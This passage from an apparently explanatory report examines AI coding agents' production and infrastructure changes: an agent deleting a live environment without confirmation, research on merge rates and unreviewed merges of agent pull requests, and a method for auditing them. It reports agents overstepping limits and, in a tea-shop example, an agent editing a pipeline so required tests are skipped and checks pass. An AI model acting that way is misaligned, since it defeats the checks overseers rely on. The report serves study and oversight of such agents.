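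The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper describes what the agent did and Amazon explains what allowed it. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but argues that any tool or person with the same role could have caused the same trouble. The role did permit the deletion, but an engineer who held it might not have chosen to delete a live environment. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production, suggests that a second person's approval had been missing. If the newspaper is right, the case resembles PocketOS in that the agent had broad access and acted without confirmation, although customers lost a service for some hours rather than their data.

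In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had several outages within about a week. The one on 5 March lasted for hours. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that complaints on Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, peaked at about 22,000, and that Amazon blamed a software deployment. The *Financial Times* article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* linked the outages to AI and cited a briefing note that would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

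Amazon denies that it introduced any such requirement and says none of the outages involved AI-written code. It says AI played a part in one of them but doesn't identify which. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls this a user error and says its systems let the effects spread too far.

The tool changed nothing itself, but its wrong advice led to an outage. The CNCF essay warns of the same danger from stale runbooks. The engineer should have checked the advice, and the tool should have shown how old its source was. Listing only the engineer's mistake would leave a whole kind of agent failure out of the record and give nobody a reason to fix the wiki.

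### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within about a week. A network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration also grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Many people online blamed AI agents. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing.

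The organisations gave more ordinary causes. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to roll out in the summer, and heavy traffic and reduced server capacity made the effects worse. The aviation agency described a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that its outage did not come from AI or agents. The others did not mention AI in their explanations, which does not rule it out, but nobody has produced evidence that an agent caused any of these outages.

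The cluster of outages was also less unusual than it looked. Walker reports that Downdetector received nearly six million US problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But the previous 30 days contained only three major outages, fewer than the typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that these were cascading failures, a decades-old problem in which one overloaded part pushes its traffic onto the next.

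AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages at the NSA and the banks. AI tools have been finding security flaws faster, and organisations are hurrying to patch them before attackers can use them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that the NSA's network had failed to come back up after such patching. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team blames botched patches for the banking outages as well. JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a bug, but a patch could have introduced it.

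In that chain of events, an AI tool finds a flaw, people decide how quickly to fix it, and the fix breaks something. Slower patching or better testing might have prevented such an outage, but tighter limits on what agents may do in production would not have. A team that counted the outage as an agent failure would choose the wrong remedy. An investigator would need to find an agent's command or advice among the causes to count it as one, and nobody has reported finding either in the November outages.

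## How agents' infrastructure changes fare in code review

Many agents cannot change production directly and instead open pull requests for people to review. Public projects on GitHub keep a record of these pull requests, so researchers can measure how often maintainers accept an agent's changes, how long that takes and whether anyone comments first.

Much of this research draws on AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. Its most-used part contains 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

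### How often maintainers merge pipeline changes

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) compared 2,383 AIDev pull requests that changed CI/CD files with 31,197 that did not. Nearly all the CI/CD changes were to GitHub Actions, GitHub's own pipeline service. Maintainers merged 67.77 percent of the pull requests with pipeline changes and 71.80 percent of the others. Across 99,930 pipeline runs, or builds, 75.59 percent succeeded when the pull request changed the pipeline and 74.87 percent succeeded when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as regular code.

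The table gives the percentages for each agent.

| Agent | Merged, with pipeline changes | Merged, without | Builds passed, with pipeline changes | Builds passed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.0 | 82.9 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Devin | 63.4 | 52.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 |
| Claude Code | 61.0 | 58.9 | 78.4 | 72.4 |
| Cursor | 60.0 | 65.7 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Copilot | 58.7 | 40.9 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
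| All | 67.8 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 |

Maintainers merged pipeline changes more often than other changes for three of the five agents. Copilot's advantage was the largest, at 17.75 percentage points in the paper's table, though the abstract gives 15.63. The overall merge rate is still lower for pipeline changes because Codex, which opened about 65 percent of all the pull requests and has the highest merge rates, edits configuration files least often. If both groups contained the five agents in the same proportions as AIDev as a whole, Ghaleb's rates would be 71.3 percent with pipeline changes and 71.2 percent without. The four-point gap therefore reflects which agents change pipelines more than how maintainers judge those changes.

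Codex also has the lowest build pass rates in the table, so a high merge rate doesn't guarantee that the builds pass. Build pass rates also depend on which runs a researcher counts. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection but counted only runs that an agent triggered through a pull request and that ended in success or failure. By that count, Copilot's builds passed 93 percent of the time and Devin's 77 percent, which reverses their order in Ghaleb's table.

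### What unmerged pull requests have in common

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sorted the same 33,596 pull requests by purpose. Maintainers merged 79 percent of those whose main purpose was a pipeline change, compared with 71 percent overall and 55 percent of those meant to improve performance. The 79 percent figure is consistent with Ghaleb's lower figure for pipeline changes, because Ghaleb counted every pull request that touched a pipeline file, including those that mainly added a feature.

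Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automated checks. Ehsani and colleagues measured these differences with Cliff's delta, whose absolute value ranges from 0, when two groups overlap completely, to 1, when every member of one group exceeds every member of the other. The absolute value was 0.24 for failing checks, 0.17 for changed lines and 0.10 for changed files, so size alone is a poor predictor of whether a pull request is merged. Each additional failing check was associated with about 15 percent lower odds of a merge.

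The researchers also sampled 600 rejected pull requests and read the 562 still available. In 228 of them, no person had meaningfully engaged with the change before it was closed. Another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed the project's builds or tests. Maintainers did not want the feature in 24 cases, including one that drew the complaint "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Only 34 were rejected because the code was incorrect or incomplete. The sample was balanced across the five agents, so these counts don't describe AIDev as a whole, where Codex dominates. But they suggest that a rejection is often weak evidence of bad code, since a pull request that duplicates a colleague's work may still contain a good pipeline file.

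### Matching mixed changes with ordinary ones

An agent that adds a feature and edits the pipeline usually changes more files than one that only adds the feature. If its pull request takes longer to merge, the size could be the reason. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, tried to separate the effect of size from that of the infrastructure changes. They used 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, with 21,855 from a newer edition of AIDev and 5,144 from another collection, MOSAIC-3M. People wrote half of the MOSAIC-3M pull requests.

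About 4.5 percent of the agents' pull requests were mixed, meaning they changed both application code and infrastructure files. In AIDev, 77 percent of these touched a CI/CD pipeline and only 10 percent touched provisioning files such as Terraform's. The results therefore apply much better to pipeline edits than to changes to servers or databases.

Soualhi and Suleiman paired each mixed pull request with one that changed only application code. Both had to come from the same agent, concern the same part of a project (such as the frontend), and use the same family of programming languages. Either both or neither had to change tests. Among the candidates, they chose the one with the closest number of application files. For example, a Copilot pull request that changes six Python files, a test and a pipeline file might be paired with another Copilot pull request that changes six Python files and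 a test. If no candidate was close enough in size, they dropped the mixed pull request. This left 687 pairs from AIDev and 80 from MOSAIC-3M.

In AIDev, the mixed pull requests took a median of 16.60 hours to merge, while their partners took 3.47 hours. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the researchers estimate that mixed changes took 3.24 times as long. Their abstract describes this as a delay to reviewed changes, but the estimate covers all 687 pairs, including those that nobody reviewed. The median difference within a pair was only 0.84 hours, so a minority of pull requests that waited a long time account for much of the 13-hour gap.

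MOSAIC-3M showed no such delay. Mixed changes took 0.79 times as long as their partners, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.67. A small delay could easily have gone undetected with 80 pairs. But a threefold delay lies well outside that interval, so the two collections' results conflict.

The matching also didn't require both members of a pair to come from the same project. Projects that let agents edit their pipelines may have slower reviewers or longer test runs, so "causal" in the paper's subtitle is too strong. AIDev also lacked the file lists for 94.5 percent of Claude Code's merged pull requests in those two months, so the paper provides very little evidence about that agent.

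### Merges without outside review

Soualhi and Suleiman call a merge silent if nobody except the author commented on or reviewed the pull request. They removed bot comments before counting. The table shows the percentage of silent merges in the matched pairs.

| Authors and collection | Application code only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 47.2 | 43.1 |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 42.5 | 56.2 |
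| People, MOSAIC-3M | 21.5 | 19.0 |

Agents' mixed changes that merged silently, with no outside attention, took a median of 26 minutes in AIDev and just under 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M. Those that got outside attention took a median of 49.80 hours in AIDev and 15.59 hours in MOSAIC-3M.

Agents' pull requests that included infrastructure were slightly less likely to merge silently than their other pull requests in AIDev, but more likely to in MOSAIC-3M. The MOSAIC-3M increase amounts to 11 pull requests out of 80 and is borderline statistically significant. The difference between agents and people is clearer, with agents' mixed changes in MOSAIC-3M merging silently about three times as often as people's.

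Agents' pull requests may be reviewed less often because agents often work for a project's own maintainers, who are used to merging their changes without asking anyone. To test this, the researchers looked only at pull requests whose authors had no formal role in the project. Outside reviewers examined 82.7 percent of the people's pull requests and 63.6 percent of the agents'. The adjusted odds of review were 63.7 percent lower for agents, a figure that looks larger than the 19-point gap because it compares odds rather than rates. This comparison covers every kind of change, not just infrastructure.

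A silent merge can still follow a careful review, since a developer who asks Codex for a change may read it closely and merge it without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes the difficulty of classifying such a review. The developer is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent counts as a tool. This distinction matters a great deal for Codex, which accounts for 90.2 percent of AIDev's silent merges, and it may explain why Codex has both the highest merge rates and the lowest build rates.

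The gap is smaller when *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* averages the rates project by project, which keeps a few very busy projects from dominating the result. By this measure, 34.5 percent of agents' pull requests and 30.5 percent of people's merged without human review. The larger gap in the pooled data may therefore come partly from the projects where agents are most active.

A recorded review may not involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agent pull requests that received a review, 57.63 percent had been reviewed only by other agents. Visible human involvement was also rare in the 364 merged agent pull requests that *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected, of which 79.1 percent showed neither a round of feedback nor a commit by a reviewer.

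### When a change alters its own test

Maintainers who merge pull requests without reading them usually rely on the pipeline to catch mistakes. That protection weakens when a pull request changes the pipeline, because the change also alters the tests used to check it. Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification.

Suppose an agent adds a feature to the tea shop's payment service and introduces a mistake in how refunds are calculated. The pipeline's `test` job would catch the mistake, and the shop requires this job to pass before anyone can merge. The agent has also written new tests that need a database the pipeline doesn't provide, so the job fails. To get past the failure, the agent edits the pipeline file so that `test` runs only when the setting `TEST_DATABASE` exists. Nobody has created that setting, so GitHub skips the whole job, including the old refund tests. According to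 GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not block a merge, even when the check is required. The pull request therefore passes its checks, and once it is merged, the shop starts refunding the wrong amounts.

The agent may not have meant to avoid the refund tests. Its condition would make sense if someone had created the setting. A reviewer who read that line could ask whether anyone had, but a maintainer who looked only at the green mark would see nothing wrong.

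When a pull request changes the pipeline, how far a passing check can be trusted depends on which job changed and how. If the agent edits only the job that publishes the documentation, the payment tests are as good a check as before. Soualhi and Suleiman write that a passing check gives no independent assurance once the pipeline has changed, which goes too far for many changes. Neither they nor Ghaleb counted how many agents' changes weakened a check.

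Pipeline changes also carry a security risk. Pipelines often hold passwords and access tokens, and an attacker who can alter a pipeline may be able to run commands with that access. GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the directory that holds the workflow files. By default, GitHub does not run workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person approves them. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement to get test results sooner (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring approval from at least one person other than the author for any change to pipelines, Terraform or Kubernetes configuration.

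### Whether the changes are reliable

Ghaleb found that pipeline changes are as reliable as ordinary code, while Soualhi and Suleiman found that maintainers often don't inspect them. These findings are compatible, since a change can work without anyone having read it, but the lack of inspection weakens Ghaleb's evidence. A merge is a useful sign of quality only if someone judged the change, and a passing build is useful only if the change left the relevant tests alone. Copilot's builds passed six percentage points more often when it changed the pipeline. It may be better at pipelines than at other code, as Ghaleb suggests, but some of those changes may have made the pipeline easier to pass.

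Agents also wrote the "regular code" in Ghaleb's comparison. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) compared agents with people in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*. They studied 349,156 infrastructure pull requests and found that maintainers merged agents' work 4.0 to 10.4 percentage points less often than people's in the same repositories.

Ghaleb's results are good evidence that agents do not do noticeably worse on pipelines than on their other work, but they don't justify merging an individual pipeline change without reading it. The case for requiring review rests more on the harm a single bad change can do than on a proven high rate of defects, because a weakened pipeline lets through mistakes in every later pull request, whoever writes it.

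### What merges and passing builds leave out

A build can only catch the problems that its checks cover. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects' existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the lines agents changed in Java but only 27.0 percent in Python. In 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Other mistakes don't break the build, such as the passwords and other credentials that *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found written directly into build files that agents had changed.

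Developers sometimes merge agent pull requests without running any checks, which leaves no build result. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found that developers with little history in a project did this with 19.1 percent of their accepted agent pull requests, compared with 11.2 percent for the most active contributors.

Merge rates also don't measure what happens after a change is merged. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched for later pull requests that corrected a merged one within 30 days. They found such a fix for 3.68 percent of agents' merges and 2.34 percent of people's over the same period. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. Results for reverts, which remove a change altogether, vary by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that within 90 days, developers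 reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, with no clear difference for the other three agents. Both studies cover all kinds of code, so the rates for infrastructure could be quite different.

None of these measures covers deployment, and many configuration mistakes appear only then. Many public projects are libraries that nobody runs as a service, so their records contain no outages. A company with its own reliability engineers and gradual releases might review pipeline changes more strictly before the merge and catch more mistakes after it.

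The three main studies are also not fully independent. Ghaleb and Ehsani's team both analysed the same pull requests, and most of Soualhi and Suleiman's come from a later edition of the same collection. All the pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier, although the papers appeared in 2026. The agents of that time ran on much weaker models, so today's agents probably write better pipeline files. It is harder to guess whether people now read those files more carefully. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that merging without review became less common over the period it covered, but agents now open far more pull requests, and the same reviewers have to divide their time among them.

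## How to audit a team's agent pull requests

A team can find out how agents perform in its own repositories by running a small version of the public studies. A good model for infrastructure work is the October 2026 study by Barrak and colleagues, which covers 349,156 pull requests from 49,241 public repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. Each one changed files for Terraform or one of four similar tools, and Terraform accounts for about five in six. A team with a few hundred pull requests can follow the same steps, mostly by hand.

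### Set the question

An audit question needs to specify a kind of change, a period, an outcome and a comparison group. "How good are our agents?" is too vague to answer by counting. The tea shop might instead ask how often agents' Terraform pull requests between July and October would have destroyed stored data or widened access, and whether people's pull requests in the same repositories would have done so less often.

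The team should write down its question, and which answer would change its practice, before anyone looks at the data. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, registered a prediction that agents' pull requests would lack evidence of testing more often than people's. Their measurements pointed the other way, and because they had registered the prediction, they had to report a reversal. Barrak and colleagues sorted tasks into those that look safe to delegate and those that need closer review, but they chose the thresholds after seeing the results. They call that part of their work exploratory, and a team should not adopt the thresholds as they stand.

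### Find all the agent work

The account that opened a pull request is a poor guide to who wrote it. Barrak and colleagues sorted authors in three steps:

1. If an agent's account opened the pull request, or its description carries an agent's signature, the agent is disclosed.
2. For the rest, they checked every commit against 14 rules. The rules look for a line naming an agent as co-author, a footer such as "Generated with Claude Code", or an agent's e-mail address. One match makes the pull request undisclosed agent work, even if a developer opened it.
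3. Among those without a match, accounts that GitHub classes as bots are bots. These are mostly conventional programs, such as Dependabot, that propose new versions of dependencies. Everything left counts as human.

This identified 10,779 disclosed and 27,842 undisclosed agent pull requests. An audit that stopped after the first step would have missed 72 percent of them.

The paper gives two figures for the share of bots among pull requests that look human because nothing in their account or description discloses an agent. The abstract has 32.9 percent and the introduction has 35.8. The counts support the first:

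111,192 / (349,156 − 10,779) = 0.329

You get the second figure only if you also remove the undisclosed agent work from the denominator, but that work looks human too until someone reads the commits. Maintainers merged only 51.8 percent of the bots' pull requests, so leaving the bots in the human group would have lowered its merge rate from 78.9 percent to about 69 percent.

The 14 rules are adapted from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), which covers more than 180 million repositories. A search for the agent's own account found 3.3 percent of the Claude Code commits that all the methods found together. Signature rules can also miss commits or match the wrong ones. An incomplete pattern for the Replit agent matched four commits, and the corrected one matched 312,705. A broad search for "codex" matched projects that had the word in a name, and some authors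 who seemed to be Claude were people named Claude. In hand-checked samples from the paper's latest data, account matches were always right, commit message matches were right 90.5 percent of the time, and author name matches were right 86.8 percent of the time. A team should therefore read a few dozen matches for each rule before trusting it.

Squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one, can erase the signatures from the main branch, so the auditor should read the original commits on the pull request. A configuration file such as `CLAUDE.md` shows that a project has prepared for an agent, but not which changes the agent made.

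A company also has evidence that outside researchers lack, such as the harness's own logs, and it can require a co-author line from now on. Some agent work will still go unidentified and be counted as human work, which makes the agent and human groups look more alike than they are.

### Draw the sample

The auditor should list pull requests by the files they change. Barrak and colleagues had to begin by searching titles and descriptions for tool names, which misses a Terraform change described only as "bigger disk for orders". They then removed demonstrations, deliberately insecure teaching projects, and copies of other repositories. They kept at most 50 pull requests per repository from each group of authors, because the busiest 1 percent of repositories held between 19 and 36 percent of each group's pull requests.

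If the remaining list is short, the team can read all of it. Otherwise it needs a random sample. To estimate a percentage to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence, the usual starting size is

n₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

and for a list of N pull requests this shrinks to

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 of 1,497 rejected fixes for *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, a sample size given by 384 / (1 + 383 / 1,497).

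That precision applies only to the sample as a whole. If 30 of the 306 pull requests came from one agent, a percentage for that agent could be off by 18 percentage points. Random samples also often miss rare events. An auditor who reads all 306 and finds no destructive change can conclude only that the true rate is probably below about 1 percent, which could still mean several lost databases a year at a busy company.

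The remedy is to sample the important pull requests at a higher rate and correct for this with weights. Dautovi and Wu took one in ten pull requests from the three most common agents but 300 of the 459 from Claude Code. In totals across agents, each sampled pull request from the three common agents therefore counts 10 times, and each one from Claude Code counts 1.53 times. For infrastructure, it makes sense to read every pull request whose Terraform plan deletes or replaces something, each with a weight of 1, and a random sample of the others.

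### Label the changes

A codebook is a written list of labels with rules for applying them. The one by Barrak and colleagues gives each pull request an action, such as create, extend, modify, fix or remove, and a target, such as network, storage or identity. Three flags cover risk:

- Destructive: the change destroys a resource that holds data, or forces its replacement. The label is "possible" when the change could do this and nothing shows that the author intended it.
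- Permissions broadened: someone or something can do more after the change than before. The labeller judges the access that results, whatever the wording of the policy.
- Security: the purpose of the change is to reduce a security risk.

Twelve ordered rules settle doubtful cases. For example, the changed lines take precedence over the title, and a change counts as a fix only if there is evidence that something was broken. Two of the researchers wrote the codebook while reading 100 pull requests and refined it on another 80. A team can use the codebook and add the resources it cares about most.

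The flags already suggest where to look. The table shows the percentage of agents' pull requests that received each flag, by action.

| Action | Broadens permissions | May destroy stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Extend existing infrastructure | 24.1 | 5.6 |
| Migrate | 12.3 | 25.3 |
| Create | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Modify settings | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| Refactor | 2.0 | 15.2 |
| Remove | 1.7 | 27.9 |
| Upgrade versions | 1.1 | 3.4 |

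The right-hand column is tentative because the sample used to test the labels contained only three destructive changes. Many of the flagged changes were probably intentional, since the task is sometimes to remove a database.

If possible, the team should hide from labellers who wrote each change. Before labelling, Barrak and colleagues deleted the names of agents and bots and replaced people's names with their roles.

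### Check the labels

Two people should label some of the same pull requests without consulting each other. Their raw agreement can mislead when a label is rare. Suppose two engineers each flag 5 of 100 pull requests as destructive, but only one pull request is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100, the one they both flagged and the 91 that neither did. Cohen's kappa compares that agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, c:

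c = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

So the engineers hardly agree about what "destructive" means, and they should rewrite the definition before labelling more. In Barrak and colleagues' final test, two people reached a kappa of 0.92 for actions and 0.85 for targets.

A language model can label more pull requests than people can read. Barrak and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna to label 231,151 pull requests, then checked the labels by having Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from another company, label the same ones. The models agreed on 82 percent of actions, 74 percent of targets and 93 percent of the reasons pull requests had been closed.

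Two models can agree and both be wrong, so a person then labelled 480 cases without seeing the models' answers. The models had agreed on half of these cases and differed on the other half. When a pull request was closed because nobody had meant to merge it, both models usually labelled the reason "unclear". By GPT-6 Luna's labels, these cases made up 5.3 percent of people's closed pull requests. After correction, the share was 28.7 percent.

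The correction is simple enough for a spreadsheet. Suppose a model flags 6 percent of the tea shop's 1,000 pull requests as destructive, and a second model gives the same answer on 900 of them. An engineer reads 50 from the agreed group and finds one more destructive change than the model did, or 2 percentage points. In 50 from the disputed group, the engineer finds five more, or 10 points. The corrected share is

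6 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.8 percent

A single pull request in the agreed group moved this estimate by 1.8 points, so corrected figures for rare labels remain rough. The researchers found the same problem in a simulation, where their 95 percent intervals for types of change contained the true value only 81 percent of the time. They drew conclusions about a difference between groups only if the difference also held under wider intervals.

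### Compare within repositories

Undisclosed agents seem to do better than people when judged by overall merge rates. The table gives the differences from people's merge rate in percentage points. The last column compares pull requests in the same repository and adjusts for size, tool and month.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged (%) | Difference overall | Difference within repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
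| People | 199,343 | 78.9 | | |
| Undisclosed agents | 27,842 | 87.4 | +8.5 | −4.0 |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 76.3 | −2.6 | −10.4 |
| Bots | 111,192 | 51.8 | −27.1 | −29.9 |

The sign changes because undisclosed agents work mostly in repositories that merge a high share of pull requests. People's own pull requests succeed 86.2 percent of the time in repositories with undisclosed agent work and 75.6 percent elsewhere.

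For example, the tea shop's reviewers are lenient in its storefront repository and strict in its network repository. In the storefront repository, they merge 72 of 80 agent pull requests (90 percent) and 19 of 20 human ones (95 percent). In the network repository, they merge 11 of 20 from agents (55 percent) and 48 of 80 from people (60 percent). The agents' merge rate is 5 points lower in each repository, but across both it is 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for people, because most of the agents' pull requests went to the lenient reviewers.

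Comparing within repositories doesn't remove every difference. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may tidy up its work before anyone else sees it. Maintainers merged 86.6 percent of Copilot's pull requests when a developer had pushed the agent's commits, but 70.3 percent when Copilot opened the pull request itself. The undisclosed agents' shortfall also varied by type of change, from 11.6 points for version upgrades to close to zero for creating, extending or modifying infrastructure.

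The auditor can make a closer comparison by pairing each agent pull request with a human one from the same repository and about the same time. Barrak and colleagues did this for 2,645 pairs that changed Terraform files for AWS. They looked for six wasteful or poorly organised patterns, including oversized machines, logs kept indefinitely and a state file with no shared storage. Agents introduced at least one of these patterns in 10.4 percent of their pull requests, and people did in 10.3 percent. Only the agent did so in 179 pairs and only the person in 176, which gives an odds ratio of 179 / 176 = 1.02, with a 95 percent interval from 0.83 to 1.25.

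That is good evidence against a large difference in either direction, although it covers only these six patterns and leaves out security and outages. The type of task mattered far more than whether an agent or a person wrote the change. Among pull requests that created new infrastructure, about 39 percent of agents' and 40 percent of people's introduced one of the patterns. Most of these lacked shared storage for the state file, the same weakness that led to the duplicates in the DataTalks.Club accident. An automatic check for shared storage would help both agents and people.

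### Find out why pull requests were closed

An audit has to establish why each pull request was rejected, because a rejection is often weak evidence of bad code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 353 rejected agent pull requests from all kinds of software work. In 126, the record showed that the agent's change had failed, for example because tests broke or a reviewer said that it didn't work. Another 110 were closed for other reasons, such as being duplicates or going a long time without activity. The researchers could not tell why the remaining 117 were rejected.

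The unknown cases limit what anyone can conclude. If none of them was an agent failure, the share of failures is

126 / 353 = 35.7 percent

and if all of them were, it is

(126 + 117) / 353 = 68.8 percent

An audit should report both bounds. Dropping the unknown cases would give 126 / 236, or 53 percent, but that assumes people who close pull requests without comment have the same reasons as people who explain why. The bounds also prevent false comparisons. Failures make up between 24 and 55 percent of Devin's rejected pull requests and between 48 and 83 percent of Codex's. These ranges overlap, so the sample doesn't establish that Codex's rejected work was worse.

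Abujadallah and colleagues studied 306 rejected bug fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude, and also found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. Of the rest, 53 were closed automatically after a period of inactivity, 21 failed builds or tests, 18 were replaced by another pull request, and 17 contained an incorrect fix. In another 26, the agent had crashed, become unreachable or hit a usage limit.

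Those 26 cases count as agent failures if a team is deciding whether it can rely on the service, but they are little evidence of the quality of the code. Adding them to the 53 cases with a problem in the change itself raises the lower bound from 17 to 26 percent. The smaller categories are uncertain too, because the two labellers had a kappa of 0.605 and a third person settled 93 disagreements.

Infrastructure pull requests are also often closed without a stated reason. Barrak and colleagues estimate that this is true of 54.0 percent of closed pull requests from undisclosed agents and 75.4 percent of those from disclosed agents. They also examined 60 closed pull requests by hand, chosen from the types of change where agents had lower merge rates. Only four were closed for a reason that explicitly concerned agent-written work.

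A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking the person who closed the pull request why they closed it, preferably within a few days. For future audits, it could add a required field where people choose from five or six reasons when they close a pull request.

### See whether a change brings its own tests

Dautovi and Wu compared 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories. For one measure, they used a fixed rule to classify changes to production code as tested or untested. A change counts as tested if the pull request includes a test file. It also counts if the repository has a test file with a similar name, with a note that nobody updated the test. Otherwise, the change counts as untested.

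Agents included test files in 32.5 percent of their pull requests, and people did so in 23.7 percent of theirs. Under the full rule, 57.7 percent of agents' code changes counted as tested, compared with 51.6 percent of people's. Adjusting for size and for whether the pull request linked to an issue reduced this 6.1-point gap to 3.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 7.1, so there may be no real difference.

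Their other three measures used a language model to judge, for example, whether a change to the whole system came with a test of the whole system. When the researchers ran the model again on the same input, between 26 and 39 percent of its verdicts changed, while the rule's verdicts never did. The model's output also sometimes listed no added test when the pull request contained one.

The researchers required the four measures to agree with human labels at least 80 percent of the time, but agreement ranged from 4 to 60 percent, with 44 percent for the fixed rule. The labels were themselves an unreliable standard, because the two human raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.154). The rule is still useful for checking whether a test file is present, but someone has to read the test to know whether it covers the change.

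Terraform changes often come without test files, so the auditor can instead look for a plan generated from the pull request's final commit and an automated check that covers the changed resource. If the pull request also edits the pipeline, the auditor should find out whether those edits weakened the checks the pull request had to pass.

### Follow merged changes

For each merged agent pull request, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched the next 30 days for merged pull requests in the same repository that carried a fix label and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change constantly, such as lists of dependency versions. The search found a possible fix for 22.9 percent of the agent pull requests. When people and a model checked whether the later change repaired the earlier one, the figure fell to 4.5 percent. A team that counted every later fix to the same file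 would overcount the pull requests that needed repair by a factor of about five.

The search for fixes has to include agents' own pull requests, because 69.6 percent of the confirmed fixes came from the agent that made the original change. It should leave out changes merged less than 30 days ago, since their fixes may not have been made yet. About half of the fixes came in the first week, so it is reasonable to check after 7 days and again after 30.

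Reverts also need a careful definition. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that developers reverted 11.5 percent of people's pull requests within 90 days, while Khosravani and Mockus found a revert rate of 1.6 percent for people's commits in projects that use Claude Code. The first study counted any commit that had a revert-style message and touched the pull request's most-changed file. In a busy file, that commit may have undone somebody else's change.

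The repository holds only part of the record of an infrastructure change. The auditor should also check whether Terraform applied the change without errors, whether anyone corrected the result by hand, and whether an incident report mentions it.

### An audit form for one infrastructure change

Terraform can supply much of the evidence for the form. The command `terraform plan -out=change.tfplan` saves a plan, and `terraform show -json change.tfplan` converts it to JSON. The pipeline should save this output on each run, because a plan made months later would compare the files with a system that has since changed. The output can contain passwords, so it needs the same protection as other secrets.

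According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the `resource_changes` section lists every resource in the configuration with its planned action. A replacement appears as both "delete" and "create", sometimes with a reason code such as `replace_because_cannot_update`. The codes may change between versions, so an automatic filter should rely on the actions. `resource_drift` shows differences between Terraform's saved record and the real resources. If `complete` is false, another round of planning and applying will probably be needed, and the current plan may not show every change.

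AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a paid check that compares an edited permissions policy with the existing one and reports new access. A separate check looks for public access. Neither check shows whether the task required the access, so a person has to determine that.

The form below covers an invented pull request at the tea shop.

| Item | Entry |
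|---|---|
| Pull request | No. 412, infrastructure repository, opened 2 November 2026 |
| Reason for selection | The plan replaces a resource; the team reads all of these (weight 1) |
| Author | Undisclosed agent. A developer opened it, but two of the three commits name Claude as co-author |
| Task | Double the disk of the orders database; let the reporting job read the sales files |
| Action and target | Modify; storage and data |
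| Plan | From the final commit, complete. One resource replaced, one updated, no drift |
| Destroys stored data? | Yes. `aws_db_instance.orders`: delete and create, `replace_because_cannot_update`. The agent also switched on disk encryption, which AWS can't add to an existing database |
| Widens access? | Yes. The reporting job could also delete the sales files, but the task called only for reading. No public access |
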